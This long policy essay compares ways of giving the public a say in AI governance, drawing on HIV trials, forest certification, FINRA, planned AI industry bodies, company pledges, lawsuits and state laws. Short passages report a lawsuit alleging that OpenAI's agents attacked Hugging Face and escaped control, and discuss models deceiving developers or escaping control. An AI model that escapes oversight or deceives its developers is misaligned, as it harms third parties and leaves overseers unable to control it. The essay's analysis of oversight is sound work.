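*Tenofovir Disoproxil Fumarate for Prevention of HIV Infection in Women* (Peterson et al., 2007) reported the combined results from Cameroon, Ghana and Nigeria. Of 936 women, two became infected on tenofovir and six on the placebo. If the drug had no effect, eight infections would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. There were so few infections partly because the Cameroonian and Nigerian sites closed early. Later trials showed that tenofovir-based pills do prevent HIV, and American regulators approved one for prevention in 2012. The protesters' demands were reasonable, but their only power was to get a trial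 stopped, and stopping it delayed an answer that would have helped women like them.

UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, and AVAC, an advocacy group for HIV prevention, responded with *Good Participatory Practice*, guidelines published in 2007 and revised in 2011. Under the guidelines, researchers should involve local people from the first planning to the announcement of results, and set aside staff and money for this. They should agree in advance on the questions that stopped the two trials, including what care an infected participant will receive and who pays for injuries. They should also record what an advisory group recommended, what they did about it and what remains unresolved.

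The guidelines are voluntary, and the evidence for them is mostly case studies. No study of advisory boards is as large or as rigorous as the comparison of chemical plants.

### Equal votes for loggers and campaigners

Environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The FSC writes standards for responsible forestry. Forest owners who want to use its label pay an independent certifier to check that they meet the standards.

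Members of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) belong to an economic, an environmental or a social chamber, and each chamber holds a third of the votes however many members it has. If 400 economic, 150 environmental and 50 social members voted on a motion to weaken a logging rule, the 50 social members would together have as much voting weight as the 400 economic members.

| Who votes in favour | Share of members | Share of weighted votes |
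|---|---|---|
| All 400 economic members | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| All 400 economic, 30 environmental and 5 social members | 72.5% | 43.3% |
| 240 economic, 90 environmental and 30 social members | 60% | 60% |

With one vote per member, the logging companies could pass the motion alone. With weighted votes, they fall short even with some support from the other chambers, because each social member's vote counts eight times as much as each economic member's. Two chambers voting together would still have 66.7% of the votes, so an organisation that wants to protect every chamber must also require a majority within each one. The example leaves out the equal split of each chamber's votes between members from richer countries and members from poorer countries.

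Outsiders can also put a company's membership at risk by filing a complaint. Greenpeace filed one after security forces attacked villagers in the Democratic Republic of Congo during a dispute with a subsidiary of the timber company Danzer. The Forest Stewardship Council cut its ties with Danzer in 2013 and restored them the following year.

The label's measured effects vary by country. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared villages in certified logging areas with similar villages elsewhere, and estimated that certification cut deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008 and respiratory infections by about a third. *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico. Both studies measure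 certification as a whole, so neither can separate the effect of the chambers from that of the audits. Greenpeace International gave up its membership in 2018 because it thought the label was not protecting forests consistently.

The FSC never had government backing, but it did have support from buyers. In 1999, after a long campaign by environmentalists, the American hardware chain Home Depot promised to give preference to certified wood. The chambers decide what the label means, but forest owners keep control of their forests because they can refuse the label and carry on logging.

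### Public governors at the brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or ban them. Federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

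FINRA's board has 12 seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Seven of the industry seats are for firms of particular sizes (three small, one mid-size and three large), according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). The public seats are not reserved for particular groups, and the board fills them without an election, from a list drawn up by its own nominating committee.

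The public majority followed a scandal. The academic paper *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) used price data to show that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. Someone who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' own regulator, had failed to stop the practice.

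In 1996 the SEC found that dealers had exercised undue influence over the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). The SEC's order imposed 14 obligations on the NASD, including substantial independent representation in its governance.

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The public share of seats, excluding the chief executive's, would fall from 54.5% (12 of 22) to between 41.7% and 47.4%. FINRA argues that its predecessor's sale of the Nasdaq market in 2006 removed the original conflict of interest, and that professional staff control enforcement decisions. The audit committee would keep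 its public majority.

FINRA needs the SEC's approval to make this change, and the public can comment on it first. The SEC published the proposal and took comments until December 4, according to its *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*. Approval is not automatic. In November, the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to reject another FINRA proposal, on arbitration. But the public majority will last only as long as the SEC supports it.

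Critics also question whether FINRA's public governors are independent of the industry. *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors*, an older InvestmentNews editorial, pointed out that one had spent a long career in the securities industry and another was co-chief executive of a hedge fund. A rule that excludes only brokers will admit many people with a similar outlook. A compliance consultant quoted in InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* raises a concern about funding. "The biggest firms contribute the most cash," he says, and he asks whether FINRA will be as tough on them as on small firms.

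Lawyers who earn their living representing investors in claims against brokers think FINRA has recently yielded to the industry. One told a House hearing that FINRA had narrowed the pool of arbitrators without notice or public comment, according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. Public governors held the majority at the time, so a majority of seats doesn't guarantee that outsiders hear about a change in time to object.

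FINRA's results are modest. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* cites a study in which about 30% of the brokers FINRA had sanctioned were still working in the industry within two years, and firms that hired them had a 25% higher rate of later misconduct than their peers. Some of those brokers may have committed offences too minor to deserve a ban. The figures also can't show whether a board with an industry majority would have done better or worse. The best evidence on that is probably how FINRA's predecessor behaved before 1996.

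### The industry bodies that AI developers have and plan

The AI industry's existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes work on safety testing and helps its members share information about threats. Only companies that build advanced models can join, and the Forum has no known seats for the public and no known power to punish members.

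The idea for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), a working name, came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed that an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, should test the most powerful AI systems before their release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies wanted to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

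Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a federal role. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would take advice from industry. That plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report.

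SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The planners had not settled whether it would run tests itself or who could join. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could later cover any model that became capable enough. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan set out no enforcement powers.

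Nothing published about SAFA gives a seat to the public, to users or to people harmed by AI. The people discussed as possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the venture capitalist David Friedberg and two former White House officials. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Some of these people might defend the public well, but they would be doing so as its proxies.

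The White House accord is further along. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "morally binding" four-point plan that centred on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports. Officials met the companies again on December 3, with SpaceX, xAI's parent, in attendance. CNA (2026) lists the dates they set:

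- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

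Under these terms, each company picks its own auditor, and its own directors judge whether it has met its commitments. The milestones include no public seats and no public comment period. Stan (2026) likewise describes board reviews and control standards in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, points to another gap in a November article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), where she asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work. SAFA's planned certification scheme would be one answer, but the audited companies would run it.

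The only detailed proposal for public seats is U.S. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for an AI charter law, which she has not yet introduced as a bill. It would put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on the board of every chartered AI company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These two directors would see confidential plans before a decision, which few outsiders can do now, but on a nine-member board the other seven could always outvote them.

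### Which features AI developers could copy

Austin argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA would have no equivalent overseer. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, similarly concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The fight over FINRA's board supports both arguments, since a federal agency imposed the board's public majority and now decides whether to keep it. The FSC is a partial counterexample because its chambers have held equal votes for decades without a supervising agency, though it relies on buyers instead.

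| Feature | Could an AI industry body adopt it now? | What gives it force elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A written record of advice and replies (HIV trials) | Yes | Funders and ethics committees that expect it |
| Equal voting blocks (FSC) | Yes, in its founding rules | Buyers who want the label |
| A public majority on the board (FINRA) | Yes, but members could later remove it | An agency that must approve the change |
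| Neighbourhood panels (chemical plants) | Only where companies build data centres | Local permits |
| Comparable reports from members and non-members (chemical plants) | Only from members | A law that covers every company |
| Refusal to take part (HIV trials) | No | Researchers' need for volunteers |

The biggest difference between an AI release and a drug trial is that a developer can release a model without the cooperation of anyone it might harm. HIV researchers had to satisfy enough of the people they were studying to fill a trial, so those people could gain a seat in a way that people affected by AI can't.

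Voting blocks are the most promising feature for SAFA. The founders could form one chamber for developers, one for independent safety researchers and one for affected people, and require a majority in each to pass any standard. In a vote on requiring members to report serious incidents within three days, the three founding companies would together hold a third of the votes, or 11.1% each, compared with 33.3% each in a body they ran alone. They could still block the rule, but they could not pass a weak one without support from the other chambers. The companies would still decide when to release their own models, because the chambers would vote only on standards.

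One reason for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to accept seats for outsiders is the suspicion their plan has already attracted. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading labs of forming a "cartel" and wrote that the real dispute over AI rules is "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Antitrust law, which limits cooperation between rivals, is another reason. Austin notes that the accord appears to give federal approval for the companies to meet on safety standards, but that the administration could still threaten antitrust action against cooperation it dislikes, such as a joint slowdown. Seats for outsiders would not settle the legal question, but they would make it much harder to portray the meetings as those of a cartel.

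Customers could give developers another reason to stay in SAFA. If hospitals, banks and government departments bought only from developers that met its standards, a company that left would lose sales. Home Depot's promise came after campaigners had spent years explaining which wood was objectionable and why. Buyers of AI would need similar help, because a model that is safe for a bank's customers may still pose risks to people the bank never deals with.

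How public members are chosen matters as much as how many seats they have. FINRA's board picks its own public governors, and some have come from finance. FSC members choose to join a chamber and vote in it, so timber companies do not decide which of their critics take part. SAFA could let patient groups, unions, fraud victims' associations and organisations outside the United States join in the same way. It could also require that public members have not worked for an AI company, had one as a client or held an investment in one for several years. It would have to pay for their time and advice, or the chamber would fill with organisations that could afford to send someone.

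SAFA's incident reports could be its most useful product for outsiders. But if only SAFA's members disclose incidents, they will look more dangerous than companies that disclose nothing, and they will have an incentive to define "incident" narrowly. In the chemical industry, King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to report. A similar federal law for AI incidents would solve the problem. Without one, SAFA could at least publish members' reports in a common format, with the number of users and the severity of each incident, so that researchers could follow each company over time.

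Community panels would be most useful near data centres, which need local permits as chemical plants do. A panel could follow the HIV guidelines on preparing for problems in advance. For example, while the company is still seeking permission to build, the panel could ask who will pay if the local water supply fails.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, argued that choices made during its design would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator for AI worked. SAFA's membership rules were still open in the autumn, so its founders could add public seats without taking votes from anyone. Once the seats are filled, adding more will mean persuading members to give up power. The accord's January deadline is a smaller, earlier opportunity for public participation. A company could publish its draft minimum standards in the first week of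 January, take comments for two weeks, and release its replies with the final text by January 31.

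## What makes a promised say hold: commitments, contracts, permits and law

A promise to take public comments on draft standards commits a company only to the extent that the company would lose something by breaking it. If it would lose nothing, it can cancel the comment period when the period becomes inconvenient. A right that the company can withdraw at will therefore gives the public weak standing, however generous its terms.

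The table lists six ways of making a promise, roughly from the cheapest to withdraw to the most expensive.

| Instrument | How the company gets out of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Stops acting on it | Dumfries House Principles |
| Published policy | Publishes a new version | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Charter or trust | Wins over directors, trustees or enough shareholders | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
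| Contract | Gets the other side's consent, or pays damages | OpenAI's agreement with California |
| Permit | Persuades the authority to change the conditions, or stops building | Local conditions on a data centre |
| Statute | Persuades legislators to change the law | California's SB 53 |

The order can change if nobody enforces the stronger instrument. In the earlier voice-model example, the consent check would cost the developer $20 million and breaking its promise to the panel would cost $15 million in bad publicity, so the developer breaks the promise. If the promise were in a contract with damages of $50 million, and the panel had a 60% chance of discovering the breach and winning in court, breaking it would cost an average of $45 million (15 + 0.6 × 50), and the developer would add the check. If the panel couldn't afford a lawyer and its chance dropped to 5%, the average cost would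 be $17.5 million, and the developer would break the contract.

### A set of principles that no company signed

On December 4, 2026, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for AI named after the Scottish house where the talks behind them began. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that ran the talks, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. One of them reads "Technical power confers no right to govern", according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. Another would have developers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", The National reports.

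Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon helped draft the text, but none of them formally signed it, and it contains no enforcement or reporting duty (Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026)). Without signatures, the companies have no formal commitment to withdraw. They did put their names to the White House accord, which makes it easier to hold one of them responsible for a breach.

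Affected people gained some sentences they can quote. The drafting talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone argued on behalf of affected people or what the companies refused to accept.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Between September 2023 and February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to stop training or deploying a model that crossed a capability threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for dropping that requirement.

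Anthropic had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

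Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to satisfy them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It now publishes goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress on them. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change was understandable but showed that methods for assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without a fixed trigger the danger could grow gradually, with no moment that raised the alarm. Other critics argued that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and that competition is the most predictable source of that disadvantage. In their view, a pledge that a developer can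 drop because its rivals are racing was never likely to hold.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that the policy had always allowed for revision, including when rivals did not adopt similar safeguards. They can also argue that a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology could force a company to do something useless or harmful. These are reasonable arguments for letting the company change the policy, but not for changing it without warning. Anthropic could have published the draft 60 days early and answered the main objections, because neither ambiguous tests nor competition from rivals made a two-month wait dangerous. Outsiders would then have had some say in the change, though the company would still have made the decision.

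### What two attorneys general won from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a commercial subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed that the commercial company should run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is registered, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court.

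Campaigners therefore addressed their arguments to those two officials. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 mostly Californian nonprofits, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Legal scholars, former employees and others wrote open letters under the name Not For Private Gain. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and that October the attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the result with what came before. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work.

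| | Before | OpenAI's 2024 proposal | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Managed it | That of a minority shareholder | Approves safety and security decisions; appoints the directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, and all profits above a cap | Reportedly 9–19%, with no cap on investors' profits | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold |

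The campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. They worried that the right to extra shares would give the nonprofit a reason to put speed ahead of caution.

OpenAI's signed agreement with the California attorney general is much harder to undo than a safety framework (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). It ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not sit on the commercial company's board. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.

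Affected people get less from the agreement. OpenAI promises to continue "to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which is almost impossible to revoke but so vague that nearly any measure would satisfy it. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission. The agreement doesn't provide a seat for the public or a way for outsiders to complain, and only the attorney general can sue OpenAI over it.

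OpenAI also ran its own consultation, appointing a commission of community leaders in April 2025 to advise on its nonprofit's philanthropy. The commission, which included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, heard from hundreds of nonprofit and community leaders. Soon after the commission reported, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits. The commission secured money for community groups, but the terms on release decisions came from officials who could go to court.

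Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Its control depends heavily on who sits on its board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board. The second such director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, notes that two of the 11 directors now sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI has therefore met the condition, but the other nine directors still owe duties to both organisations.

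In September 2026 Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that the promised meetings had not told the state enough. On November 16 he sued both the nonprofit and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control while missing signs that its agents had escaped.

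No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published a technical report and a separate independent report (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). If the state wins on its claims about public safety statements, a company that misdescribes its precautions could face penalties even if it never signed an agreement.

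### A ledger that a buyer could enforce

Most affected people have no attorney general negotiating for them. A contract between a developer and one of its customers could give them some rights, and Mushkani has designed a record-keeping system, the Participation Ledger, that such a contract could require. It has five parts:

1. An evidence standard sets out what to record about each contribution, including how organisers recruited the person, what the person consented to, what they were paid, and how others may reuse the material.
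2. Influence tracing requires the system's maintainers to name the contributions behind each change to a model, dataset or rule.
3. Tests of change check how the system behaves before and after a change. Maintainers rerun the tests on later versions, so they notice if an old problem returns.
4. Capability Vouchers are the community representatives' rights, described earlier, to pause or restrict a function.
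5. Participation Credits record when someone's contribution proves useful again, for example when a test they suggested catches a fault. The organisation can then pay them.

In Mushkani's example, residents notice that AI-generated designs for a public space leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The maintainers log the complaint, fix the fault and write a test for it. If a later version fails the test, a representative can pause the function until the maintainers fix it and rerun the test.

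Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban AI projects and found that only one stated what it paid participants. None fully recorded which contributions led to which changes. The projects may have kept better records than they published, but participants could not have fully traced their influence from the public documents.

The ledger has no legal force by itself, but a city could give it some by requiring the supplier, as a condition of purchase, to deliver an up-to-date ledger and test results with every release. Residents would still not be parties to the contract. In American law, outsiders can generally enforce a contract only if the parties intended to benefit them, so the city should name a residents' organisation in the contract and spell out its right to sue.

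Larger customers also have more leverage. A developer might give up one city's business rather than rerun its tests for every release, but it would be more reluctant to lose a national health service. Mushkani also warns that credits could tempt people to submit poor tests for money, and that detailed records could expose critics to retaliation. He suggests caps on credits, outside audits and pseudonyms.

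### Families who sued over chatbots

People whose relatives died after using a chatbot had no contract or governance seat to rely on, so some went to court. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with a Character.AI chatbot, and she sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That autumn Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

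Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Within a week OpenAI promised parental controls, which it released at the end of September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death.

These changes reached millions of families who had not sued. The lawsuits probably did much to bring the changes about, since they followed so closely, but the companies were also under pressure from state attorneys general, a federal inquiry into companion chatbots, and a Senate hearing at which parents testified.

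A company can withdraw a product change as easily as a published policy, so Garcia also campaigned for SB 243, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. California has since passed laws on children's use of companion chatbots and on toys with built-in chatbots (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

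After their children died, the families used the courts, the press and the legislature to obtain a right that no developer can withdraw. They can enforce it without waiting for an official.

### Neighbours who could refuse a data centre

People living near a proposed data centre can act before harm occurs, because the company needs local permission to build. IHRB recommends that they use this leverage to negotiate community benefit agreements, which are contracts on matters such as environmental protection, infrastructure and local jobs. It warns that these agreements work only where communities have the capacity and bargaining power to negotiate.

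Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, shows how limited a local government's zoning power can be. In September 2025 its board refused to rezone farmland for a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. In return, Related Digital agreed to limits on noise and water use and to pay about $14 million: $8 million for fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for community projects. The payment was about 0.2% of the project's reported cost of more than $7 billion.

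The township got lasting terms because the settlement took the form of a court judgment, which the developer can't cancel on its own. But the board settled on behalf of residents, many of whom still wanted no data centre.

Residents of Tucson, Arizona, objected to how much water a large data centre would use, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site. The developer pursued the project outside the city limits with an air-cooled design that needs much less water. Residents seem to have changed the feature they objected to most, although they did not stop the project.

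Neighbours' leverage shrinks once construction starts, so they need a signed agreement before the vote on the permit. It should specify who will measure the noise and water use, who can go to court, and whether a later owner must keep to the same terms. None of this gives them influence over the models that will run in the building.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

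| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public input before a decision | Not required | Not required | Community consultation is an optional way to research risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

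SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, and requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a channel through which anyone can report a critical safety incident. It does not require the developer or the state to answer. If a model escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone, that may not count as a critical safety incident unless the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe.

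The EU code gives copyright holders a clearer right to an answer from developers than it gives people harmed in other ways, such as victims of fraud committed with a model. Its copyright chapter requires a developer to name a contact for rights holders and to deal with their substantiated complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. Its safety chapter requires developers to make it easier for users and others to report serious incidents, but not to reply to the people who report them.

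Neither American law lets injured members of the public sue under it, and the penalties are small. The voice-model developer would lose $2 million for each day of delay, so the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, equals its losses from half a day of delay. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which equals the same developer's losses from 300 days of delay.

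SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to quietly break its published framework. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, and if it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the explanation can come after the change, and the developer doesn't have to consult anyone. Anthropic says the documents it uses to comply with such laws include a separate compliance framework, so the duty to give reasons may not cover every change to its better-known policy.

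Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identifies a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. The developer would write both the framework and the report, and decide what to redact from the report. The yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the redactions were justified. She suggests that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions.

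### Who had access when the EU wrote its code

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU code, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Developers of general-purpose models also had dedicated workshops with the drafters. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in 2025 that this gave the largest companies privileged access, while civil society groups often had to submit questions through an online tool and vote on which ones the drafters should answer.

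The European Commission had explained from the start that developers would have their own workshops because they were the ones who would have to follow the code. That is a good reason to ask them what is technically feasible, but not to give them more time than others to discuss which harms should count, since the people who suffer those harms know at least as much about them.

The list of harms did change during the drafting. Early drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, made this optional. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The timing doesn't prove that the workshops caused the change, and developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created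 legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

### Laws can be withdrawn too

A company can't repeal a statute, but it can lobby a higher authority to override it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic processes, not any one lab, should set the pace of AI development. It asks Congress to build a national law on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, and then to override state laws on the same risks. A federal centre would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

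Khan mainly worries that Congress could switch off the state laws quickly, while the evaluation methods meant to replace them may take years to develop. Her analysis also suggests why federal rules could give the public a firmer place than company policies do. An agency must take and answer public comments when it changes binding rules as well as when it first makes them.

OpenAI's blueprint would leave youth protection, electricity and environmental policy to the states, so bereaved families and the neighbours of data centres would keep most of the leverage they have won. People exposed to a catastrophic misuse of AI would lose their state protections and get federal ones modelled on them, including enforceable consequences for companies that break the rules and liability for severe harms. Khan points out that the blueprint states this liability as a single principle and leaves policymakers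 to turn it into a workable standard, so its value is hard to judge.

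## When participation becomes ceremonial

Laws and contracts can more easily require a company to hold a consultation than to consider what participants say. Participation is ceremonial when a company carries it out and publicises it although nothing the participants said could have changed the decision. The same consultation can be ceremonial for one decision but not for another. Suppose members of the public rewrite a chatbot's warnings at a workshop, and the company then cites the workshop as evidence that the public supported the chatbot's release. The participants influenced the warnings, but their part in the release was ceremonial if the company would have released the chatbot whatever they had said.

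Participants can lose an argument and still influence the decision. The First Nations that opposed the Trans Mountain pipeline could not stop it, but their objections led to a second round of consultation and a new condition on the route. A panel's participation can also be ceremonial even when it gets everything it asked for, if the company had already settled on the same plan. Whether participation was ceremonial depends on what the company would have done if the participants had said something else, which outsiders can't observe directly.

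A long record makes it easier to tell whether a company takes its panel seriously. Suppose a company with an open mind changes its plan 30% of the time when its panel objects. It would still reject five objections in a row about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), so five rejections are weak evidence that it ignores its panel. Ten in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Few AI panels have lasted long enough to build such a record, so critics mostly have to judge a panel by how the company set it up.

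### Why sincere people run ceremonies

The classic explanation comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), who concluded in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt departments, procedures and rules because society expects a proper organisation to have them. For example, personnel departments appeared in all sorts of organisations once psychologists had a theory of personnel selection and a way of certifying people to practise it. Theorists had assumed that organisational structures exist to coordinate work efficiently, but researchers kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. An organisation that does what society expects gains legitimacy, resources and a defence against claims of negligence, whether or not the structure achieves anything.

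The structure an organisation is expected to have often gets in the way of its work, so the organisation lets the two become disconnected. Managers stop inspecting closely and trust that everyone is acting in good faith. Sociologists call this gap decoupling, and they have since documented it in schools, companies, government agencies and police forces. One team at an AI company can sincerely run a public forum while another ships the product on schedule, and nobody is responsible for connecting their work.

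The theory also explains why the popularity of consultation is poor evidence that it works. *To be truly participative* observes that every major AI lab now conducts some form of public consultation. If Meyer and Rowan are right, consultation could spread this widely whether it improved decisions or merely made the labs look responsible.

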